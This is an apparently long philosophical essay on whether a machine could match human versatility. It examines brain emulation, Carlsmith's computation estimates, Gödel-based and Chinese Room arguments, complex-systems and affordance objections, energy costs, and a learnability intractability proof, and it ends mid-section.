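Voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain vary continuously, whereas a digital computer rounds them. If the brain is chaotic, the rounding errors will grow. This looks like a serious problem for the claim that a computer can simulate a brain closely enough.

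Predicting what a particular person will do would require a stricter match. Matching the person's capabilities requires only Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, that the error stay below the brain's own noise. Chalmers had given the reason fifteen years earlier. Random disturbances in living tissue constantly alter the finer digits of every quantity. If someone's ability to deal with a burst pipe depended on the tenth decimal place of a voltage, it would come and go from one second to the next. People keep their abilities, so those abilities must depend on features that the noise does not disrupt.

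Weather models show the same difference between predicting and reproducing. No model can forecast whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon three months ahead, but a good one produces fronts and storms that the real atmosphere could have produced. Similarly, a simulated brain that chose different words from the original would be just as articulate.

The reply has two limits. Unlike noise, which pushes in all directions, rounding errors could always push in the same direction, for example by slowly weakening simulated synapses over simulated months. This drift could be harmful even if each error were far smaller than the noise, and ruling it out would require running the simulation for a long time. The reply also covers only the precision of the quantities in the model. If the model leaves out a hormone, the presence of noise is no reason to think the omission harmless.

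### The emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned these ideas into an argument about what people will actually build:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "Before long" means within centuries. A "defeater" is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a war or a decision not to go ahead. "Emulation" is used more loosely than in Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, and requires simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour.

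Chalmers defends premise 1 by analogy with the rest of the body: every organ appears to be a system of parts that interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to treat the brain differently. The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected this premise because he thought Gödel's theorem showed that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Chalmers considers the most important remaining objection to be a strong form of dualism, in which the brain is affected by non-physical processes that can't be emulated. He is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

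Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus object to premise 2, since both deny that a computational machine could emulate human thinking. Chalmers replies that an AI doesn't have to be a computational machine. If the brain uses an uncomputable quantum process, engineers might build a device that uses it too. With this reply, Chalmers keeps the conclusion that a machine could match a person but gives up the claim that the same computation would be enough. The reply also means that Penrose, as Chalmers reads him, has given no reason to accept the upper-bound view.

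Premise 2 has another difficulty. The argument from physics is that a computer can in principle simulate the brain's smallest processes as closely as one likes, but the premise is about what people will be able to do within centuries. Chalmers supports this by extrapolating from the general progress of science, which he thinks has no obvious limits in this area. Someone could accept everything he says about physics and still expect such a simulation to need more resources than people will have by then.

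Searle and Ned Block object to premise 3, arguing that a system could duplicate human behaviour without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by stipulating that intelligence is measured by behaviour and behavioural dispositions alone. The stipulation is harmless when the question is about capability, and it makes premise 3 true almost by definition. The word "approximate" still needs care, because an emulation that resembled a person on ordinary days but went wrong in rare emergencies might count as an approximate match without having a person's task versatility.

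### Matching only the inputs and outputs

The argument so far requires the machine to share the brain's internal organisation. The philosopher Michael Pelczar argues in a recent paper, *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, that this requirement is stronger than necessary. He holds that any system with the same input-output properties as a person's brain has the same beliefs, desires and intelligence as that person, whatever happens between input and output.

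Pelczar gives two arguments that cognitive traits are input-output traits. The first is that beliefs, desires and the like are whatever is primarily responsible for intelligent behaviour, and that the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs is primarily responsible for it. The second is that natural selection favoured brains for their cognitive traits but could do so only through behaviour, and the brain's wiring affects behaviour only by affecting how inputs lead to outputs. Pelczar admits that a more orthodox functionalist can resist both arguments by insisting that cognition also depends on how the brain gets from inputs to outputs. He replies that nobody has given a good reason for adding this condition.

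The usual test case is Blockhead, an imaginary being that Block invented. In Pelczar's version, a computer with an enormous set of spreadsheets controls a human body. At each moment the computer looks up the current state of the senses in the open sheet, sends the muscles the signal listed next to it, and opens the next sheet as instructed. The sheets are so complete that the body behaves exactly as it would have with its original brain. Because the computer changes sheets after each step, its response to an input can depend on earlier inputs, so the sheets can reproduce even the effects of learning. Most functionalists deny that Blockhead has a mind, but Pelczar thinks it has one just like the original person's.

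This disagreement hardly matters for capability, since a machine that matches behaviour perfectly is just as capable with or without a mind. Pelczar's position is useful because it allows designs unlike the brain. If he is right, engineers don't have to discover how neurons produce intelligent behaviour, as long as they find some mechanism that produces it.

Blockhead is not such a mechanism. Pelczar acknowledges that building it would take more resources than the physical universe contains. Even if the senses had only two possible states and the computer consulted a sheet ten times a second, there would be 2²⁷⁰ possible histories after 27 seconds, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that intelligence consisted largely in avoiding this kind of exponential growth. Pelczar replies that an inefficient mind is still a mind, and he may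 be right about minds. But a machine has finite memory, so it can't store a separate answer for every situation and must find regularities that cover many at once. Whoever filled in Blockhead's sheets would also have needed to know in advance what the person would do in every case.

If a machine has the same organisation as the brain, that is a reason to trust it in untested situations. Engineers who chose a different design would also give up that reason and would need another.

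### The amount of computation

Matching the brain's amount of computation is much less demanding, and Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the best-known recent figure for it.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates an amount of computation that would be enough to do what the brain does, not the smallest possible amount. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. One can work out how many bricks would do the job of that steel, and that number would be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

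Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model how brain cells signal to one another. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumes that each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He gets the same range for determining when neurons fire, by allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons. He thinks that learning probably fits within this range, and that other kinds of signalling, most of them slower or less precise, would not add much.

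His other methods are less reliable:

- **Functional method.** This starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations a second would do the work of the retina, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals more accurately suggest 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
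- **Limit method.** Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, a brain using about 20 watts could erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits per second. Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases, and Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight.
- **Communication method.** This uses the rate at which information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

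He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. These are personal judgements. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he consulted may not be representative. An estimate based only on one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

A machine also needs resources other than arithmetic, such as memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synapse strengths and so had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

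The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the whole approach in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which quotes Carlsmith's estimate as an example of the fallacy that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that abstract thought draws on the systems for perception and movement, and that people can't separate reasoning from emotion.

This criticism is fair to anyone who expects human-level AI to follow from faster hardware, but less fair to Carlsmith, who says in the sentence she quotes that the right software may be very hard to create. Some of her evidence also concerns links between regions of the brain. If abstract thought uses the brain's maps of the body, an estimate for the whole brain already includes the computation in those maps. Her objection would count against the estimate itself if some of the work behind human abilities took place outside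 the brain, because an estimate based on brain cells would omit it.

The total amount of computation is a poor guide to capability. A person about 32 years old has lived for roughly 10⁹ seconds. If their brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it has done about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. These totals are about 20 and 500 times the person's, but neither system had a person's task versatility.

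So on Carlsmith's central estimate, a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough for human versatility, regardless of how a machine uses it. But this result depends on the estimate. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the lifetime total would be 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than was used to train GPT-4 and less than was used to train Grok 4. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would be 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the amount used to train Grok 4.

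The sum does not show that Carlsmith's figure is too low, because he claims only that it would be enough with the right software. It is also not evidence for the upper-bound view, since the two systems were organised differently from a brain and learned from very different material. The comparison is also uneven because the person's total covers everything the brain did in those years, not only learning, while the machines' totals cover only training. The person's total also leaves out the evolution that produced a brain ready to learn.

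### A proof of possibility

If the physics of the brain is computable, and simulating the brain at a feasible level of detail is enough to reproduce its abilities, then a machine with human versatility is possible, and the upper-bound view is false as a claim about all machines. But the argument doesn't show how to build such a machine, just as a proof that an equation has a solution may give no practical way to find it.

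Chalmers says that his arguments do not tell us how people will first create AI. He names brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible routes, and doubts only that direct programming will succeed. He also offers an argument that doesn't involve copying a brain. He reasons that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat.

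Chalmers adds that emulation would probably not be easy to improve. Once a copy of a brain is accurate enough, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Its makers would have to modify it instead, and for that they would need to know which features of the brain make people versatile.

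## The view that thinking is not computation

Philosophers, physicists and biologists have argued against premise 2, that what matters in the brain is computation, or premise 3, that a machine can carry it out. But some of their arguments are about insight or understanding and have little bearing on what a machine could do.

### Gödel's theorem and human insight

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by rules that a machine could follow. For any such system F that is rich enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

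Lucas in 1961, and Penrose in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), argued that a machine that reasons by the rules of F never arrives at G, whereas a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. They applied the same argument to any other machine proposed as a model of the human mathematician, since each has an unprovable statement of its own. Penrose believes that the mind is physical, so he concluded that the brain uses physics no computer can calculate, which denies premise 3. Lucas concluded that the mind is not a machine of any kind, and someone who agrees with him could deny premise 1 instead.

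The usual reply, which Putnam gave in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that F is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that the ordinary rules of arithmetic are consistent. But Lucas and Penrose need the same confidence about whatever system would describe all of a person's mathematical reasoning, and nobody has written that system down. Careful people have also been wrong about consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system meant to provide a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him it contained a contradiction.

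Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people were such systems, they couldn't prove that their own reasoning is consistent, and it seems that they can't. Penrose answered that mathematicians' mistakes are slips they can correct, and that his argument is about the ideal they are trying to meet. He would still have to show that people can know this ideal to be consistent. A machine might also make slips and correct them. Turing said in 1947 that such theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't claimed to be infallible.

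Even a sound version of the argument would show little about versatility. Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, points out that people might know truths no machine can prove and still use only computable abilities to deal with their surroundings. Crossing a river, for example, does not require a person to recognise the unprovable statement of their own mind.

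### The Chinese Room

In 1980, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the rulebook prescribes and passes it back. The rulebook is in effect a computer program. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the form of symbols, and their form does not determine what they mean.

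Searle accepts premise 1 and at least the core of premise 3. In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he treats it as obvious that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He denies premise 2 because he thinks the brain's biology is what matters for understanding. He also denies premise 4 if "ability" includes understanding.

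The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems. The dispute continues over language models. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list, compares looking for understanding in a model's weights to looking for it in individual neurons.

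Whether the room understands Chinese doesn't matter for capability, because Searle stipulates that it answers as well as a native speaker. A critic who wants to use the room against machine versatility has to add a premise, such as that a system without understanding will eventually fail in an unfamiliar situation. This premise conflicts with the thought experiment, since a native speaker can answer unfamiliar questions and the room therefore can too. If Searle is right that nothing in the room understands Chinese, the room is an example of versatile conversation without understanding. A critic could say that no such rulebook is possible, but would need a different argument to show it.

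Searle's 1990 lecture makes a separate argument against premise 2. He argues that computation operates on symbols, and that nothing in the physics of a circuit makes one voltage a 0 and another a 1. People assign those meanings. Searle compares this with chairs. A rock may have the right shape, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. He therefore thinks the claim "the brain is a digital computer" is too unclear even to be false. He grants that a stricter definition of computation, which required real causal relations between a program's states, could probably avoid the result that his wall runs WordStar, but he maintains that the symbols would still depend on somebody's interpretation. Chalmers offers a definition of this stricter kind.

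A defender of the argument from the brain can give up the word "symbol", because premise 2 requires only a causal pattern that a machine can reproduce. Searle allows that scientists might find a pattern of events in the brain that matches the steps of a program, but he objects that such a pattern wouldn't explain how the brain works. A word processor simulates a typewriter, he says, and nobody thinks that typewriters work by running word-processing software. His point about explanation is fair, but the argument only requires the machine to match the brain's capability, and a word processor connected to a printer does everything people wanted from a typewriter.

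In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff revives the dispute in a more general form, arguing that computational models can't be literally true of the real systems they are meant to describe. Frances Egan defends the opposite view in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, and Kirchhoff responds in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan* that she confuses the model with the system being modelled. If he is right, every computational model of the brain is an idealisation that leaves something out. Whether a machine built from such a model would be less capable depends on whether the omitted details affect behaviour, which is again the question of scale separation.

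### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that machines cannot match human capabilities, because human intelligence depends on processes no computer can model well enough.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns complex systems, which they identify by seven features. For example, the elements of such a system come and go, and the same element can change its function. The system draws energy from outside and so doesn't settle into equilibrium, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and its behaviour is chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no computational model, digital or analogue, of a system with all seven features can be "adequate and synoptic", meaning accurate enough for someone to engineer the system or emulate its behaviour for the purpose at hand.

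Simon reconstructs two arguments from this claim. The coping argument is directed at premise 2:

1. Some complex systems are impossible to model adequately on a computer.
2. People cope in a world full of such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of those systems adequately.

Therefore, brains are not computers.

The emulation argument is directed at premise 3. The brain is one of these complex systems, so no computer can model it well enough to emulate it. If no computer can emulate it, the brain is not a computer.

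Landgrebe and Smith support the claim about modelling partly with a short proof. A program running on a computer, they say, is a simple, logical system, so it can model only simple, logical systems. Simon replies that they confuse a physical mock-up, which has to resemble its object, with a mathematical description, which doesn't. Landgrebe and Smith's survey of particular modelling problems is more persuasive. The equations for many systems have no exact solution, and chaos often defeats approximation. But the lack of an exact solution doesn't always prevent accurate prediction. There is no general formula for the paths of several bodies under gravity, yet NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres across, seven million miles away, and changed its course. NASA still can't forecast the weather a month ahead, so Simon grants that some systems are impossible to model adequately and attacks the other premises.

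He objects that "coping" could mean either mastering complex systems or muddling through with rules of thumb, and that people cope only in the second sense. Someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people would have astonishing control over all three, and nobody has that. Most investors fail to beat the market, and people who don't know whether it will rain pack both an umbrella and sun cream. A computer can follow rules of thumb too, and it doesn't need an adequate model of the weather to pack an umbrella.

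Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that people cope because their brains and bodies are dynamically coupled to their surroundings. A standard example of coupling is the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and close a valve, which slows the engine without anything calculating its speed. But a governor is a simple, predictable device, as Simon notes, and computers can run many models of this kind. He claims that it's very hard to name an intellectual ability that computation couldn't provide at least as well as any known alternative, though he doesn't claim to have proved that computation is enough for human intelligence.

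Simon objects that the emulation argument shifts between two meanings of "emulation", copying one individual and producing another system of the same type. A model can be realistic without predicting the individual case, as with models of the weather. It may be impossible to build a copy of Simon that would make every difficult choice as he would, but that doesn't prevent anyone from building a system with human-level intelligence. The argument works only if "emulation" means an exact copy when Landgrebe and Smith say that it is impossible, and a system of the same type when they infer that brains are not computers.

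The same difficulty applies to artificial neural networks. Nobody could build a copy of a network that would always make the same decisions without knowing the exact strengths of its connections, since a slight change in one connection might change a critical decision and lead to different behaviour from then on. If this were enough to show that something is not a computer, then a neural network running on a computer would not be one.

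Landgrebe and Smith might reply that a machine could produce only something *like* human intelligence. Simon answers with the example of the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler from the 1980s. Its timing grid was fairly coarse, so it couldn't reproduce all the variations in a human drummer's timing. Its output was still music, and a sceptic would have to show that the differences made it something else. Likewise, an artificial mind could differ from every human mind and still be as intelligent.

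This analogy works well against the demand for an exact copy, but less well for task versatility. A machine with a narrower range of rhythms than a drummer can still make music, but a machine that handles a narrower range of situations than a person is by definition less versatile. So Simon has shown that a machine needn't pass for human, but he leaves open whether its range could be as wide as a person's.

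Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, concedes somewhat more to Landgrebe and Smith, arguing that they show that machine intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematics, but not logically impossible. If he is right, their book supports a claim about what people know how to build, and new mathematics could overturn that claim.

### New uses for an engine block

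The argument most directly about versatility comes from biology. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. People often find affordances that no designer intended, as when somebody stops a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape. Their main example is the engine block of a car, and with it the argument goes like this:

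1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things. Someone with a coconut and no tools may notice that the corner of an engine block would crack it.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and further uses depend on goals and circumstances that don't exist yet.
3. One use does not follow from another. The block works as a paperweight because it is heavy, and nobody could deduce from this that its corners crack coconuts.
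4. An algorithm works by deduction from an "ontology", a stock of objects, properties and operations that its designers have fixed. It can combine them in vast numbers of ways but can't add to them.
5. An algorithm can therefore find only those uses that its ontology already implies.
6. Organisms can find others.

They conclude that no algorithm can do everything an organism does. If they are right, premises 2 and 3 are false, and so is the physical Church-Turing thesis.

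Roli and colleagues extend the argument to robots. Their example is a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it would also learn that the block can move to the left, and it has no way to tell which discovery is useful. It may need to combine several such discoveries to succeed, and it gets no sign of progress until the coconut breaks. They conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck or because someone had programmed in the necessary knowledge.

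Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give a more general version. They say that algorithms operate in a small world, where every problem is already well defined, whereas organisms live in a large one, where anything might matter. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out the relevant features of its situation. To do this by searching through possible features, it would first have to decide which ones to search, which would require another search, and so on without end. They infer that no algorithm can pick out what is relevant. On their account, organisms can because they build and maintain their own bodies and can die, so some things are good or bad for them. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, also holds that only living systems set their own goals. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies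 of organizational closure*, return to the idea of self-maintaining organisation behind this account.

### Whether the argument excludes machines that learn

The argument from the engine block is strong against a fixed set of rules. Automated planners of the kind Roli and colleagues describe choose among actions whose conditions and effects a programmer has written down. If the programmer recorded the block's weight but not its hardness, the planner will never use it to crack anything. Roli and colleagues say that to crack a coconut, the planner would need the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, a rule that such corners break breakable things, and the fact that coconuts are breakable.

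A learning system could acquire all three from experience. If it had seen nuts break on stones and plates break on table edges, it might judge from the look and feel of the engine block that its corners are hard too. A person who cracks a coconut on an engine block for the first time also knows already that hard corners break brittle things. Roli and colleagues could object that the system would only be inferring from what it already knew, but few human discoveries would count if such prior knowledge disqualified them.

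Roli and colleagues argue that even a deep learning network's ontology is fixed, though only implicitly, by the algorithm, the training scenario and the variables in the data. "Fixed" could mean two things here. One is that the equipment is fixed, as a robot's sensors and motors certainly are. If its camera has a million pixels with 256 levels each, it can register 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images and no others. But every way of cracking a coconut that the robot could see or carry out is some sequence of those images and its possible movements, so the list of inputs and outputs doesn't exclude any of them. People have fixed equipment too, with about a million fibres in each optic nerve and some 600 muscles, and Roli and colleagues don't think that this confines them to a fixed list of uses for an object.

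A system can, however, form new concepts from its inputs. Nobody has to give a network a variable for "hard enough to crack a coconut", since training can produce an internal feature that serves the same purpose. The learning rule may stay fixed, but to show that this limits the system, Roli and colleagues would need an example of a use that a person could find but the rule could never lead to, and the engine block is not one.

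Roli and colleagues' claim that organisms are not computable has a similar gap. They rely partly on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no formal model captures everything a living system can do. They add that people can always extend a model to cover behaviour it missed, though the process never ends. So every model misses some behaviour, but this does not mean that all models miss the same behaviour. They need that stronger claim to show that organisms do something no computer could do.

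The coconut robot raises a real difficulty. A system that explores at random, with no sign of progress until the end, may take far too long to find a solution that needs several steps. But this is a problem of efficiency, and it gets smaller as the system brings more knowledge to the task. A person who knew nothing about hard or heavy objects would have the same problem. Tests can show how well learning systems deal with it.

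The regress that Jaeger and colleagues describe is also avoidable. It would be endless only if a system had to run another search to choose each way of narrowing down its situation. Their own example of a bacterium shows how to stop it. The bacterium swims towards nutrients without working out that they matter, because trial and error over many generations built in the response. Training could give a machine habits of attention in much the same way. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the machine's habits serve a purpose its designers imposed, whereas the bacterium acts to keep itself alive.

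That difference matters for what Castelfranchi called motivational autonomy but much less for versatility, because the robot in the example already has a goal, and the hardness of the engine block is relevant to that goal no matter who chose it. Roli and colleagues also claim that an algorithmic agent's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so that nothing it does comes from its own history. This is wrong for any machine with a memory. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about language models, whose weights and recent text both retain traces of the past.

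Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic the way organisms pick out what is relevant, though never completely. Roli and colleagues admit that if nobody can distinguish a sophisticated imitation from real agency by observation, "our argument may be of no practical importance", but they answer that their account still explains more about living things. That may be a good reason for a biologist to prefer it, but a machine that nobody could tell from a versatile agent in any situation would be just as capable as one. To preserve the upper-bound view, they would have to show that the imitation fails in situations that people can handle.

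## The view that a brain's computation is too costly to copy or to learn

Someone can accept that a machine with the brain's abilities is possible in principle and still think that building or running one would take more resources than anyone could ever provide. It might use too much energy or take too long to learn human behaviour from examples, or finding a working design might take as much trial and error as evolution did. The strength of each objection depends on how much energy, time or trial and error would be needed.

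### Living tissue as a cheap material

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that brains use little energy because they exploit the particular properties of living cells, and that the same functions would therefore take too much energy to be practical in any other material.

Philosophers call a computation medium independent if it doesn't matter what physical stuff carries it out. Chirimuuta finds this notion unhelpful because it ignores cost. For example, nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. She proposes a stricter notion. What a system does is *practically medium independent* if there is a formal description of the system that meets two conditions:

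1. People could implement it in a fundamentally different material with the resources they can reasonably expect to have.
2. It is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do.

Some old analogue calculators used a turning metal disc, and they meet both conditions because a rigid plastic disc would do the same job. It is hard to meet both with brains. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run, but they track only the brain's electrical signals, and only roughly. They leave out the chemical processes that govern how connections change, so Chirimuuta isn't surprised that they learn at very different rates from animals. A description that included the molecules might account for everything, but simulating that chemistry takes so much computing power that nobody can scale it up even to the circuit behind one cognitive task.

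To explain why evolution would have produced such a brain, she imagines using a forearm to send signals. The arm carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and far more if every angle counts, though the receiver will then misread it more often. The code with many angles relies on how an arm moves, so it would be hard to transfer to a candle or a flag. A digital computer resembles the two-position arm. It uses two voltage ranges and none of the chip's other properties, and it needs energy to run fans that keep those properties from interfering.

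Chirimuuta argues that if the fine details of brain tissue made no difference to what the brain does, their capacity to carry information would go unused, and that natural selection would have worked against this waste. Neurons use a lot of energy, but large nervous systems help animals survive, so selection favoured brains that got the most signalling out of the least energy. Most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that need little energy. Neurons use electrical spikes, which need more, only for fast messages over long distances.

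This is a good explanation of the brain's efficiency, but it doesn't follow that a machine has to be as efficient. An animal must find food for its brain, whereas a data centre can buy electricity. A machine could do the same job wastefully as long as the waste was not enormous, and Chirimuuta doesn't estimate how large it would be. She says that someone could, and that the estimate might reveal either a limit of current technology or a need for resources on a cosmic scale. The evidence on how much detail matters is mixed. She herself cites a study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

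Her conclusion is also narrower than the upper-bound view. She denies that digital hardware can feasibly support "human-like" general intelligence. By this she means the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, achieved by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She allows that neural networks might have an alien form of information processing that people would want to call intelligence. Even if such a machine were as versatile as a person, it would not contradict her argument.

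### Joules per operation

Takahashi gives figures for checking how large the waste would be. He assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. He compares this with the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, k_B T ln 2 (where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature), which is about 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

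Ordinary arithmetic erases information because the result doesn't determine the inputs. Given only the sum 7, nobody can tell whether it came from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. Takahashi estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses between N and N log N bits. For N = 10 that is 10 to about 33 bits, so the minimum energy per operation is between

10 × 2.87×10⁻²¹ ≈ 3×10⁻²⁰ J and 33 × 2.87×10⁻²¹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁹ J.

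Takahashi gives the minimum energy per operation as 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is at least ten times too high by his own formula. Correcting the figure strengthens his conclusion. The brain uses roughly 10,000 to 35,000 times the minimum on each operation, so the physical limit is far too low to rule out an everyday device that does as many operations on the same power.

Real chips are far less efficient. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip from 2022, at up to 700 watts and about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 7×10⁻¹³ joules per operation, 700 times Takahashi's figure for the brain. Newer chips are more efficient but have not closed this gap.

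Even so, 10¹⁶ operations a second would take only about 7 kilowatts on such chips, excluding cooling and other equipment. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost only 70 cents an hour. Chirimuuta cites a larger gap, between about 17 watts for a brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster. Her source describes this gap as "up to six orders of magnitude", but the two figures differ by a factor of about 120,000, or five orders of magnitude. If Takahashi's estimate of the brain's computation is right, though, 2 megawatts would power enough H100s to match the operations of nearly 300 brains.

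Chirimuuta would reply that any such estimate is far too low if it leaves out chemical signalling. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave rough estimates of the operations per second needed to simulate a brain in real time at finer levels of detail. Multiplying these by the energy per operation gives the power required.

| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second | Power on H100 chips | Power at 10⁻¹⁹ J per operation |
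|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi's estimate for the brain | 10¹⁶ | 7 kW | 1 mW |
| Networks of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 700 kW | 0.1 W |
| Detailed electrical behaviour of neurons | 10²² | 7 GW | 1 kW |
| Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters as well | 10²⁵ | 7 TW | 1 MW |

Seven gigawatts is the output of several large power stations, and seven terawatts is about twice the world's average electricity generation. Chirimuuta is right that nobody can afford a simulation on today's chips if it has to track chemical concentrations throughout the brain, but many companies could pay for the electricity if simulating spiking neurons is enough. Most participants in the 2007 workshop poll guessed that the necessary level of detail lay within this range, where the power required runs from a large office building's consumption to more than the whole world's.

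The last column shows that no law of physics would prevent a computer from tracking the metabolites, since one operating near the Landauer limit could do so on about half the power of the cluster that Chirimuuta mentions. But nobody knows how to build such a computer, and she sets aside speculation about unrealistic new technologies. Takahashi adds that the limit doesn't apply to computations that lose no information, such as some quantum and molecular processes, but he considers it uncertain when such machines would be available.

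### Learning human behaviour from examples

Engineers who can't simulate a brain might instead train a machine on examples of what people do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that this is also infeasible. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use every machine-learning method that anyone will ever invent.

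Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. A situation is up to n bits long. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. The examples come from a distribution D, from which the engineer can draw repeatedly. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most a given size K. With probability at least δ(n), its algorithm A must satisfy

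Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of picking a human behaviour at random. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small but must not be negligible, meaning that for some fixed d each is at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. This is a very weak requirement. With n = 100 and d = 2, it would be met if one attempt in 10,000 yielded a program that beat chance by one part in 10,000.

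A method is tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which eventually outgrows any fixed power of n, is about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is that no tractable method solves AI-by-Learning.

They prove it by showing that a fast solution would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, the solver receives samples (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one. The solver is also promised that either some efficient program of size k or less always predicts y from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true.

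Learning to predict y from samples can be hard even when a short program can do it. Suppose that y is the output of a cipher with a secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts y every time, but the samples look random to anyone without the key.

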